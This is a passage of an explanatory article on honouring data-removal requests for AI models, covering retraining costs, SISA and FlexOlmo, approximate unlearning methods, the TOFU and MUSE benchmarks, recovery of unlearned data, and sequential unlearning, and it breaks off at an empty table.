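Suppose a training run costs $50 million and takes three months, and the developer receives 1,000 valid requests a month. The assumed cost is about a tenth of the Grok 4 estimate, and the duration is close to the 100 days that Stanford HAI reports some leading runs have exceeded. The developer collects requests and honours them all in the next run, a practice CNIL accepts.

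| Time between runs | Requests per run | Cost per request | Cost per year | Wait for a model without the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3,000 | about $16,700 | $200 million | 3 to 6 months |
| 6 months | 6,000 | about $8,300 | $100 million | 3 to 9 months |
| 12 months | 12,000 | about $4,200 | $50 million | 3 to 15 months |

On all three schedules, only people who write just before a run begins get a new model within the GDPR's three-month limit. To meet the limit for everyone, the developer would have to shorten the runs. With three times as many chips, or about 35,000, it might finish a run in one month and start one every two months. At $2 an hour per chip, the cost rises to $25,000 a request, or $300 million a year.

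In this example, full retraining is expensive because of the deadline, not the growing number of requests. Twice as many requests would halve the computing cost per request and leave the yearly computing bill unchanged, though the developer would have more claims to check and more data to find.

The table also attributes the whole cost of each run to removal requests. A developer that trains a new model every year anyway could honour a year's requests in that run with little extra computing. If it moved to a quarterly schedule only because of the requests, the three extra runs would cost $150 million, or $12,500 for each of the year's 12,000 requests.

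Quarterly retraining would be expensive for a large developer, but it is hard to call it unaffordable. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. The quarterly schedule in the table would cost 0.5% of the annual figure. A company of that size probably trains more expensive models, but even four runs a year at Grok 4's estimated price would come to about 5%. The money would go toward producing nearly the same model again, and the chips would be unavailable for other work.

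### Do frequent releases help?

AI companies often release new models, but those built on an existing base model don't shorten the illustrator's wait. Suppose a developer trains a base model in January and builds products on it in April, July and October. If the illustrator opts out in February, the fox may still be in the weights of all three products. The relevant interval in the table is the time between base models, which can be much longer than the time between product launches.

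Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of release a new model is. Denain and Wu think the models that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai sold to customers without releasing them publicly were probably built with a little extra training on the same bases as the released ones. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset size or training duration for several of their largest models. Unless the developer says when it finalised the dataset for the current base, someone who sent a request six months ago can't tell whether a new release honours it.

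### Retraining only a part

A developer can save some of the cost of retraining by restarting from a checkpoint that predates the data to be removed. If there is one item to remove and it lies at a random point in the run, the developer can reuse half the run on average. With K such items, the developer has to restart before the earliest one, which on average comes 1/(K + 1) of the way through. The developer can therefore reuse an average of a tenth of the run with nine items, and a thousandth with 999.

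The best-known attempt to do better is SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated, and the method works as follows:

1. The developer divides the training data at random into S parts, called *shards*, and puts each item in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange no information, so an item can influence only one of them.
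3. It divides each shard into slices. It trains the shard's model on one slice and saves the weights, then adds a second slice, trains further and saves again, until it has used the whole shard.
4. To answer a query, the system asks all S models and combines their answers, in the simplest case by majority vote.

When a removal request arrives, the developer looks up the item's shard and slice, deletes the item, and retrains that shard's model from the checkpoint saved before the slice. With 20 shards, retraining one shard's model takes about a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining. Slicing makes this at most a further 1.5 times faster on average, but requires storing the checkpoints.

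These savings shrink quickly as requests accumulate. A given shard has a chance of 1 − 1/S of escaping one randomly placed item, and a chance of (1 − 1/S)^K of escaping K of them. The average number of shards that contain at least one of the K items is therefore

S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K).

With 20 shards, removing 10 items affects about 8 shards, removing 60 affects about 19, and removing 100 affects nearly all 20. In their experiments, Bourtoule and colleagues found that the advantage over full retraining disappeared once requests exceeded three times the number of shards.

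Batching helps because the developer retrains each affected shard once, however many of the items it contained. Handling 100 items one at a time means retraining a shard 100 times, which takes as much computing as five full runs. Handling them in a single batch takes slightly less than one full run. But retraining an ordinary model without those 100 items also takes one full run, so SISA saves almost no computing at that batch size.

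In the example of 1,000 requests a month, ten arrive about every seven hours. If each concerned a single item and the developer retrained after every ten, each batch would take 40% of a full run, and the month's batches would add up to 40 full runs. Retraining once at the end of the month would take one full run. The developer would need more than 1,400 shards for even half of them to be unaffected by 1,000 items.

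Some requests also cover many items. If twenty online directories list the treasurer's address and their pages are spread at random across the 20 shards, removing them all affects about 13 shards. The developer could put every copy in the same shard, but only if it had identified the copies before training.

Bourtoule and colleagues cite evidence that real removal requests concern only about one training item in a million. In a dataset the size of CommonPool, that is still 12,800 items, enough to affect each of 20 shards many times. A larger dataset helps only if the developer also creates more shards.

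Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest predicting which data is most likely to attract requests and putting it in a few small shards. The developer can then retrain those shards often and leave the rest unchanged. A language model developer might, for example, separate personal web pages from old public records. They warn that this could make a model less fair. People may ask for removal because a system treats their group badly, and confining that group's data to a few shards could make the treatment worse.

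### What SISA costs in accuracy

Each model in a SISA system learns from only a fraction of the data, which does little harm to accuracy on simple tasks. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues removed 8 items from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and 18 items from a dataset of photographed house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. With more than 20 shards, accuracy on simple tasks fell by more than 5 points.

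The results were much worse on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Removing 39 items was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of photographs with the correct label among the system's top five predictions fell by 19.45 percentage points. Each shard had too few pictures of each category for its model to learn from.

Bourtoule and colleagues narrowed the accuracy gap by starting with a model already trained on ImageNet, a public dataset, and using SISA only to adapt it to a smaller set of pictures in 100 categories. With 10 shards, accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points when counting only the model's best guess, and by less than 1 point when counting its five best guesses. This approach saves computing only when the data to be removed was used in the adaptation stage. To remove a picture from the original ImageNet training, the developer has to retrain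 from the beginning.

SISA is also a poor fit for chatbots. Its majority vote suits a *classifier*, a model that chooses from a fixed list of labels. For models that generate data, *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) had to replace the vote by combining samples from each model. That can work for rows of a table, but not for a single coherent answer to a user. A chatbot could instead average its models' probabilities for each next token, but it would have to run every model for every answer. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) was still developing the method to remove whole categories from convolutional networks, which are common in image classification.

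According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee of exact removal holds when people's requests don't depend on the models the developer has published. An illustrator who complains because the model reproduced the fox is reacting to the model, as many rights holders do. The paper restores a guarantee for such cases by modifying the method to draw each shard independently. One item may then land in several shards, so removing it would take more retraining.

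### Keeping contributors' data apart

Random shards scatter one publisher's catalogue across the whole system, so it makes more sense to group data that is likely to be removed together. Hutson and colleagues describe an earlier design for classifiers, ARCANE, which trains a separate network for each category. In tests on standard image collections, it cut removal time from nearly 45 minutes to about three, and accuracy on the other categories fell by less than a percentage point. The developer has to keep an exact map of which network used which record.

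*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a language model, with one part for each contributor of data. The model is a *mixture of experts*, a network that contains several modules, called experts, and a *router* that selects which experts process each token. In most such models, the developer trains all the experts together. In FlexOlmo, each contributor receives a copy of a model trained on public text, freezes its existing weights, and trains one new expert alongside them on its own data. The contributor also trains a short list of numbers that the router uses to identify text suited to that expert. Because every expert is trained to work with the same frozen public model, the developer can combine the experts without training them together. To remove a contributor, the developer deletes that contributor's expert and its entry in the router.

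Shi and colleagues trained the public model on 1 trillion tokens and added seven experts, each trained on 50 billion tokens of a particular kind of text, such as news, code or Reddit posts. These sets stood in for the private collections of real contributors. The combined model has 37 billion weights. It averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. When they removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little.

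Training the experts separately lowers quality somewhat. In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a mixture of experts trained jointly on the same data scored 51.5. But the joint model used about twice as much computing, and with FlexOlmo's computing budget and half the data, it scored 46.3. FlexOlmo can also take more computing to run. A version with three experts needed 2.5 times as much per answer as a standard model with 7 billion weights, although it scored higher.

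This design nearly solves the problem for a newspaper or picture agency that contributes a whole collection under a licence. The contributor can withdraw the collection when the licence expires, and the developer doesn't have to retrain anything. Withdrawing a single article takes more work, because the developer or contributor has to retrain that expert, on about a twentieth as many tokens as the public model used. If someone has quoted the article on a public blog, the quoted text may remain in the public model.

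The treasurer gains much less, since the choir's contact page would normally be in the public text. Every expert starts as a copy of part of the public model, so removing the page exactly would mean retraining the public model and then all seven experts. Participants at Gray and Smith's roundtable suggested training the base on safe information and later adding the data more likely to attract requests. A developer could follow that advice by licensing its base data or filtering out personal details, but would have to do so before the first training run.

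Separate experts can also leak data while in use. Shi and colleagues gave their models the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics set and tried ten times to extract the rest of each. They recovered 1.6% of the documents from a model trained directly on that set and 0.7% from FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert. They also recovered 0.1% from a model not trained on the set, so some of the matches were probably predictable text. Shi and colleagues advise contributors with private data to use *differential privacy*, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the weights.

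### Copies the developer can't replace

Retraining produces a new model and leaves the old one as it was. If no one else has the weights, the developer can switch off the old version and move its customers to the new one. Customers may object, because the retrained model can behave differently in ways unrelated to the removal, and they will have to test their products again. If the developer keeps the old version available for them, the treasurer's address remains available too.

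A developer that has published its weights can't switch off the copies people have downloaded. Stanford HAI found that publishing weights without restrictions was the second most common way to release the 95 notable models it counted from 2025, after access through the developer's own servers. Uploads to Hugging Face have tripled since 2023. A licence can require users to replace an old version, as The Stack's terms do for its dataset, but users still have to notice the new version and switch to it. FlexOlmo's weights are also public, so deleting an expert from the official model doesn't remove it from downloaded copies.

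Removals are harder to apply to models that others have built on the original. When another company trains a published model further on its own data, the new model keeps much of what the original had memorised, as the Danish model built on Comma did. To apply a removal, that company would have to repeat its additional training on the retrained original. This costs far less than a full run, but the company needs to know about the removal, still have its own data and be willing to release a new version. Other developers may have built on its model in turn, and they would have to do the same.

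A developer can also train a model on another model's answers, a practice called *distillation*, without having the original's weights. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model, for this purpose. Most such answers contain nothing anyone has asked to remove, but if one included the treasurer's address, the address would be in the second company's training data as ordinary text, with no link to the choir's website. Retraining the first model wouldn't change the second, and the treasurer would have to send a new request to a company that may not know where the address came from.

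## Does machine unlearning remove the data or hide it?

Approximate unlearning alters an existing model's weights and costs far less than retraining. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) timed eight methods on language models with 7 billion weights. The slowest took 9.11 seconds on eight graphics chips for each batch of about 65,000 tokens. At that speed, ten passes over 0.8 million tokens of news articles take less than 20 minutes, or about 2.5 chip-hours. Training a model that size from scratch can take 184,000 chip-hours, so unlearning takes tens of thousands of times less computing, even allowing for different chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the unlearning run costs about $5. Finding the data, choosing the settings and testing the result would probably cost more than the run.

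After unlearning, a chatbot may stop giving out the choir treasurer's address either because the weights no longer contain it or because the model still contains it but has learned not to output it. Someone who types the treasurer's name sees the same result either way, but a hidden address can come back. The difference also matters legally, because the EDPB and the Munich court both apply the law to the weights as well as the outputs.

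### The definition of success

Unlearning aims to produce a model that nobody can distinguish from one retrained without the forget set. The full training data D consists of the forget set F and the remaining data R. Training is a procedure A that produces a model M = A(D), and unlearning is a procedure U that turns M into a new model U(M). Unlearning is *exact* if U(M) is as likely as A(R) to be any particular model.

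The approximate version allows a small difference. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, give the usual definition, which borrows from differential privacy. For every set B of possible models, it requires

P[U(M) is in B] ≤ e^ε × P[A(R) is in B] + δ,

and the same inequality with U(M) and A(R) exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the ratio of the two probabilities can be from 1, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. If both are zero, unlearning is exact.

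Suppose B contains every model that gives out the treasurer's address when asked a certain question. Retraining without the choir's page might still produce such a model 1% of the time, perhaps by guessing. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, unlearning could produce one at most about 1.1% of the time. The same ε and δ apply to every other question, including those nobody thought to test. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about exact unlearning, which requires equal distributions, not just matching answers to a finite list of prompts.

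Some simple models can meet the exact definition. A naive Bayes classifier, a common basis for early spam filters, stores little more than counts of how often each word appears in each category. Subtracting a deleted message from the counts leaves exactly the model that retraining would produce.

For somewhat more complex models, a developer can estimate how removing an item would change the best weights. If the weights w minimise the total loss, the new weights are approximately w + H⁻¹∇ℓ. ∇ℓ is the gradient of the removed item's loss, and H, the *Hessian*, is a table of how the loss on the remaining data curves for every pair of weights. A model with 7 billion weights would need a table of about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this calculation intractable for large language models.

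The estimate also works best when the loss has a single lowest point, but a neural network's loss has many low points, and each training run can approach a different one. Bogen and colleagues note that a method may still work reasonably well when its mathematical assumptions fail, but it then loses its guarantee. SISA keeps its guarantee, but they point out that nobody can convert a finished model, such as Meta's Llama 3 405B, to such methods.

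A developer also cannot directly check whether a large model meets the definition, because that would require retraining it many times and comparing the results. Researchers instead look for signs in the model's behaviour that unlearning worked, and most of the methods they test come with no guarantee.

### Gradient ascent and its repairs

The simplest method, *gradient ascent*, adjusts the weights to increase the loss L on the forget set. It moves them from w to w + η∇L, reversing the sign of the ordinary training update, w − η∇L. Each step makes the treasurer's address less probable.

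This doesn't exactly reverse the original training steps, because the model has trained on a great deal of other text since it first processed the choir's page. It also has no natural stopping point, because the loss on a passage is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the passage, and −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues show that even after the model has stopped predicting a passage, each further step can change its output by as much as before. In their tests, the unlearned model briefly became more like the retrained one, then quickly less like it. Its performance on other tasks fell to zero, and it wrote gibberish. They call this *catastrophic collapse*.

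The usual repair adds a term for the retain set:

L_total = −L_forget + λL_retain.

The procedure now minimises L_total, which raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the loss on the retain set low. The number λ sets the weight of the retain set. In another version, the second term penalises differences between the model's next-token probabilities on retained text and those of the original model, measured by KL divergence.

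The two terms often push the same weights in opposite directions. Ren and colleagues describe attempts to reduce this conflict by rescaling their gradients or freezing the weights that matter most for retained abilities. The second term protects only what the retain set represents. A developer that removes the treasurer's page and uses encyclopedia articles as its retain set might not notice that the model has become worse at answering questions about choirs.

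*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced, slows gradient ascent down as it succeeds. Its loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β),

where r is the model's current probability of a forget-set answer divided by its probability before unlearning, and β is a positive setting. The resulting step is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start, r is 1 and so is the multiplier. With β = 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues used, the multiplier falls to about 0.02 once an answer is 10²⁰ times less probable than before. The method therefore almost stops pushing on passages it has already dealt with. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that it moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

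*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared gradient ascent with negative preference optimization (NPO) and found that gradient ascent had a greater capacity to remove the targeted data. NPO's better performance on other tasks may therefore come partly from removing less of that data.

### Methods that redirect the model

As a language model processes text, each layer passes a list of numbers, called *activations*, to the next. *Representation misdirection* changes some of the model's weights so that text about the forget set produces activations that point in a random direction. It doesn't try to reverse training. If the treasurer's name produces such activations, the later layers no longer receive the signals they need to produce the address.

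Ren and colleagues classify both this method and training the model to answer "I don't know" as suppression, because they control the model's behaviour but are not designed to remove the information inside it. The weights that store the address may hardly change in either case, and a question that mentions the choir but not the treasurer might not trigger the redirection.

The image-model counterpart is *concept erasure*, in which a developer tries to remove an artist's name, a character or some other idea from an image generator. The target is usually a phrase rather than a set of files. The developer adjusts the weights so that the phrase no longer guides noise removal the way it did before. For example, the model might learn to treat the name of the illustrator who drew the fox in a raincoat like the phrase "an illustration", so users who type the name would get a generic picture.

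Concept erasure could help artists whose main complaint is that people use their names to generate imitations, which neither copyright law nor retraining reliably prevents. But it may leave a memorised picture accessible. Someone who types the original caption of the fox picture, which may not include the illustrator's name, could still get that picture.

The boundaries of a concept are also hard to define. Bogen and colleagues use the example of Spider-Man. A model trained without any official pictures of him can still learn his appearance from photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Removing everything related to comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might work, but it would also remove a lot of material that nobody asked to remove. Bogen and colleagues add that a method that suppresses copies of one picture of Mickey Mouse may not work for another, and may affect other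 cartoon mice.

### TOFU: removing invented authors

To measure unlearning, researchers need to know exactly what a model learned from the forget set. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by inventing 200 authors. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each one, covering details such as birthplace, parents' jobs and books. They fine-tuned two language models on all 4,000 pairs, then used four unlearning methods to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For comparison, they also trained models on data that excluded those authors.

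Their main test checks whether the model still gives correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones. For each question about a removed author, they divided the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a correct one, after adjusting for length. A statistical test then compared these ratios with those from the model that had never trained on the authors. They call the resulting p-value *forget quality*. By the usual convention, a value below 0.05 means the test has detected a difference between the two models.

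All four unlearning methods failed. When the models had to forget only two invented authors, no method reached the test's 0.05 threshold, even after ten passes over the data. With larger forget sets, some models passed the test but had become unusable. One model, asked about an invented author's future plans, ended its answer with "running running running". The damage also spread to related subjects. In one experiment, performance fell sharply on the other invented authors and less on real ones, while general knowledge hardly changed.

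Maini and colleagues expected private people to be easier to remove than celebrities, since a private person might appear in only a few documents. Removing two authors harmed the rest of the model less than removing twenty did, but the models still differed detectably from models never trained on those authors.

Later methods scored much better. Zhang, Lin and colleagues reported reasonable results with NPO when removing half of the invented authors, while earlier methods performed poorly when removing a tenth. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) introduced ULD, which reached a forget quality of 0.99, out of a maximum of 1, when removing two authors.

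ULD gets an almost perfect score without removing any information from the model, which is a good reason to distrust the test. The method trains a second model to remember the forget set, then subtracts a fraction of that model's next-token scores from the original model's whenever it generates an answer. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that the original weights don't change, so the information is still there. The developer also now has a second model that contains it.

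A high p-value is also weak evidence when the forget set is small. Two authors provide only 40 questions, so a statistical test can easily miss a real difference. The benchmark is still popular, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

### MUSE: removing news articles and novels

Lee and colleagues used real text. They trained one model on BBC news articles published after the model's release and another on the Harry Potter books, then tried to remove some of the articles and all of the books. They tested whether each unlearned model could continue a removed passage word for word, answer questions about it and still answer questions about retained material. Each score measures overlap with the correct text on a scale from 0 to 100. These are some of the results for the news articles:

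| Model | Continuing removed articles | Questions about removed articles | Questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| NPO with retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| NPO with KL term | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 |

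The retrained model gets some answers right by guessing common phrases and drawing on general knowledge, so a score of zero is a sign of damage. Gradient ascent left the model unable to answer questions about anything. NPO with a retain loss almost eliminated word-for-word copying, but the model still answered many questions about the articles. That might satisfy a publisher, whose copyright doesn't cover the facts, but not the treasurer, who wants a fact removed from the model.

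Another approach, called *task vectors*, trains the model further on the forget set, measures how the weights change and subtracts that change from the original weights. It lowered the Harry Potter model's score for continuing the books only from 99.8 to 99.7.

Lee and colleagues also tried membership inference, which could still detect the removed articles after most of the methods. Some methods left the articles looking like training data, while others made them look unnaturally improbable, which also made them detectable. Marino and colleagues call this second problem the "Streisand effect", because trying to hide something can draw attention to it. On this test, gradient ascent alone came close to the retrained model for the news articles, but only by making the model useless. Removing more text at once, up to 3.3 million tokens, further reduced the model's performance on retained articles.

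Both benchmarks are easier than a real request in one respect, because the researchers added the forget set in a short extra round of training and knew exactly what it contained. The choir's page would be somewhere among the trillions of tokens in the main training run.

### What comes back

Many people who run language models on their own computers first compress them by *quantisation*, which rounds each weight to the nearest of a small number of allowed values so that it takes fewer bits to store. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, used the MUSE data to test whether quantisation would undo unlearning. Models unlearned with methods designed to protect their other abilities kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After quantisation to 4 bits per weight, they kept an average of 83%.

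Their explanation is that these methods barely change the weights. To avoid damaging the model, researchers typically use steps at least ten times smaller than in ordinary training. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.51, and the compressed model allows only multiples of 0.1. Both values round to 0.5, so the change disappears. If this happens to most of the weights, compressing the unlearned model produces nearly the same model as compressing the original.

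Larger changes survive rounding better but do more damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues limited the larger changes to the parts of the model most closely connected to the forget set. This reduced recovery, but the results depended heavily on the settings.

Further training can also bring back unlearned material. Bogen and colleagues cite research in which a model that had unlearned hazardous biological information could answer questions about it again after training on unrelated, harmless text. A company that further trains a published model could therefore undo a removal without knowing it.

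Addresses and identity numbers behave differently from general knowledge. Hu and colleagues trained a model on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 people they had invented. They then tested five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO. Compression alone recovered little of the removed information. But when the researchers examined the model's internal probabilities, they recovered up to 97% of the postcodes that one version of gradient ascent had supposedly removed, even though the same model usually produced nonsense when asked directly.

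The recovery was possible because unlearning had made the correct postcodes conspicuously less probable than others. There would be no reason to expect this in a model that had never trained on them. The 97% is the highest figure Hu and colleagues highlight, not an average, but they say that their recovery methods were simple and that better ones would probably find more.

The risk to the treasurer therefore depends on who has the weights. If the developer keeps them private, outsiders can usually see only the chatbot's answers, and unlearning may make the address much harder to get. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can compress the model, train it further or examine its probabilities.

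### Removing data and preventing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that much of the confusion about unlearning comes from treating two aims as one. The first is to remove the effect of particular training data from the weights. The second is to prevent the model from producing certain outputs. Achieving either one doesn't guarantee the other.

If a law requires the developer to remove the data from the model, suppressing the output probably isn't enough. Removing the data may not keep the information out of the output, either. A model retrained without someone's phone number can still generate that number by chance, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. It might also infer a person's health from similar people in the training data and details in a user's prompt. If a user supplies the removed information in a prompt, the model can reason about it as though it had never been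 removed.

The right aim depends on the complaint. Someone who never agreed to the use of their data may be satisfied once the developer removes it, even if the model can still guess things about them. Removing the choir's page would do little for the treasurer if the model could still produce the address. After the Munich judgments, a rights holder in GEMA's position may need both.

Even the first aim can be hard to specify. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove pictures of one person should cover family photographs, or pictures where the person is only in the background. Retraining doesn't avoid this problem, because somebody has to decide what to leave out before the run begins.

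They still expect unlearning to provide limited benefits alongside other measures, such as filters and terms of use, and suggest that judges and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts instead of demanding perfect results. They also thought the technical methods were unlikely to improve significantly soon. Hu and colleagues' 2026 results support that prediction for the five methods they tested, but all five date from 2024 or earlier.

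Marino and colleagues accept many of these criticisms but object to using the word "unlearning" so broadly. They would limit it to methods that change a model's weights, and would discuss filters separately. They also argue that some uses don't require a privacy guarantee. If a medical model was trained on mislabelled data, for example, its developer can unlearn those examples and check whether the model's diagnoses become more accurate. Removing only some of the bad examples may be enough, although Marino and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that partial removal can backfire.

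This defence is convincing where the developer can measure the benefit directly, but it offers less to people who make removal requests. Marino and colleagues include copyright among six possible uses of unlearning under the EU's AI Act, but deliberately leave out erasure under the GDPR because earlier research had covered it. An improvement in the model's accuracy wouldn't tell the treasurer whether anyone can still recover the address, which is what matters for an erasure request.

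Ren and colleagues question whether complete removal is always necessary. They suggest that data protection law may demand strong guarantees, while suppression may be enough to keep a model from giving dangerous instructions. On that view, a developer with private weights could reasonably use unlearning to reduce the risk to the treasurer until it trains its next base model without the choir's page. If it does, it should tell the treasurer that it has made the address harder to obtain, not that it has erased the address.

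Even successful unlearning would remove data only from the model's weights. Xu and colleagues reviewed research up to August 2026 and found that testing a model can't establish that data has been removed from the whole system around it. A chatbot may also keep the address in a search index, a cache or a record of earlier conversations. If the developer later trains the model on those conversations, the address can enter the weights again as new data.

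## What happens when removals are applied one after another?

A method that removes one set of data from a model may fail when the developer uses it again for a later request. In *sequential unlearning*, each round of removal starts from the weights that the previous round produced.

Legal deadlines make repeated rounds hard to avoid. Lee and colleagues give the example of one person who asks for removal under the GDPR and another who asks 31 days later. A developer that must act on each request within a month can't handle both in one round. It needs about one round a month, or 24 for a model in use for two years.

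### Why many small removals do more damage

In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways the damage builds up. One is accumulation, because every round slightly reduces the model's general ability. If each round takes away 3% of the remaining performance, the model keeps 54% after 20 rounds and less than 5% after 100. Ren and colleagues expect developers to face far more than 20 requests, and note that the loss per round is often much greater than 3%. To lose only 5% over 1,000 rounds, a method could reduce performance by no more than about 0.005% each time.

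The other is overlap between requests. Suppose the developer removes the choir treasurer's page in May and a similar page from another choir in June. The May removal has already made the June page less probable, but the developer applies the same force as before and changes the model more than necessary. Wuerkaixi and colleagues call this *cascading degradation*. They removed five groups of invented authors from a model, one after another, and found that it had partly forgotten the later groups before they tried to remove them. The model's general ability declined only mildly when they removed all the groups together, but fell much more when they removed them to the same degree one after another. They also proved, for a simple classifier and gradient ascent, that removing one set of data makes the later removal of a related set change the classifier more than it would have alone.

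A new removal can also undo an old one. In May, the developer raised L₁, the loss on the treasurer's page. If the June round changes the weights by Δ, it changes L₁ by approximately ∇L₁ · Δ. Ordinary unlearning methods don't prevent this change from being negative, which would make the treasurer's address more probable again. An update at right angles to ∇L₁ would leave L₁ almost unchanged. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) presents a method based on this kind of condition, for developers who no longer have the data they removed earlier. On two benchmarks, unlearning methods preserved more general ability with the restriction than without it, and removal was no weaker.

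### Tests with a few rounds

In most experiments, researchers train a model on some extra text, divide the part to be removed into batches, and unlearn one batch at a time. After each round they test the model on the batch just removed and on material it should keep. Some also retest the earlier batches.

Lee and colleagues removed four batches of BBC articles, each of about 0.8 million tokens, and performance on the retained articles declined over the four rounds. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports the same test with SimNPO, a variant of NPO. The score for retained knowledge fell 37%, from 0.475 after the first round to 0.298 after the fourth. Adding a term to the training loss that separates the model's activations for removed text from those for other text cut that decline to 3%. But with this term, the score for removal fell from 0.839 to 0.604 over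 the four rounds. The overall scores with and without the term ended up close, so it mainly shifted the harm from the model's users to the people whose requests came last.

With a weaker version of the term, retained knowledge was 0.473 after one round, about the same as without the term, but fell to 0.103 after three. A developer who had tested only the first removal would have had no warning of this drop.

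The decline can be avoided over four rounds. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) repeated the BBC test with a larger retain set, taken from pretraining text, and found that both its own method and NPO with a KL term preserved the model's abilities well. Part of the damage in other experiments may therefore come from protecting too narrow a range of material. A developer that has kept its training data could use a much broader retain set than most researchers can.

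In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) removed 400 questions and answers about TOFU's invented authors in five rounds of 80. Their method trains a classifier to guess whose data an answer came from. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers that the classifier doesn't attribute to people who requested removal. Over the five rounds, the model stayed close to a retrained one on the removed questions and kept what Lu and colleagues call "decent" performance on the rest. The classifier must learn to recognise each owner's data, which is practical for 200 authors but much harder for the millions of people in a web crawl.

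Wuerkaixi and colleagues also used TOFU, removing four authors in each of five rounds from a small model, Phi-1.5. Over the five rounds, the model's general ability score fell from 0.52 to 0.08 with gradient ascent and a retain loss, to 0.18 with NPO and a retain loss, and to 0.45 with their own method, ALKN. ALKN is a version of task vectors. It uses gentler training targets for text that the model has partly forgotten, tries to change different weights in each round, and takes smaller steps on weights that earlier rounds changed.

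Text from a single series was harder to remove. Using NPO with a retain loss to remove three Harry Potter books from a Llama 2 model, one at a time, reduced the model's score for completing unrelated sentences from 0.76 to zero. ALKN left the score at 0.56, still a drop of about a quarter after only three requests.

To keep the competing methods from collapsing, Wuerkaixi and colleagues halved the training step size after every round. That is reasonable in a test of five rounds, but by the tenth round the steps would be about one five-hundredth of their original size. People who asked late would get a much weaker removal, and compressing the model could erase such small changes.

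### Ten books

In *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested removals that resemble takedown requests. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on ten books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright works, then removed one book at a time, ten from Llama and six from Mistral. After each removal, they gave the model 100-token openings from the book just removed, all the books removed earlier and 100 other books, and compared its continuations with the real text. They also ran two tests of general ability.

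Several standard methods collapsed as removals accumulated. On Mistral, task vectors failed after the third book, and gradient ascent combined with training on other books failed after the fourth. NPO kept the models working but left copying close to its original level.

Dou and colleagues' method, Stable Sequential Unlearning, also starts from task vectors. It trains the model on the book to be removed and on deliberately mismatched continuations, changing only the weights most sensitive to that material, then subtracts the change. In one set of runs on Llama, the model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam fell from 66.3% after the first book was removed to 63.0% after the sixth. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that their method still weakens reasoning and conversation.

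With every unlearning method tested, the model's output again became more similar to a book that had already been removed in some later rounds. Further training on unrelated text can restore unlearned material, and each new removal is training of this kind. A novel that passes the developer's test in March may therefore fail it in September, after the developer has processed other authors' requests.

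### Three hundred requests

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, tested a much longer sequence of removals. They had GPT-4o write 600 items, split equally among personal details, imitations of copyrighted material such as papers and code, and harmful text such as rumours. They trained five models, with up to 14 billion weights each, on all 600 items and then removed 300 of the items, one per request.

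Gradient ascent caused little harm when applied once. When it was applied repeatedly to Llama 3 8B, performance on both the removed and the retained items declined rapidly within 25 requests.

Xu and colleagues scored each model against one trained without the removed items. A score of 1 means that the two perform equally, and a score of 0.8 means that the unlearned model is 20% above or below the other. In this table for Llama 3 8B, the first number in each cell is for the removed items and the second for the retained ones:

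| Method | After 60 requests | After 180 requests | After 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
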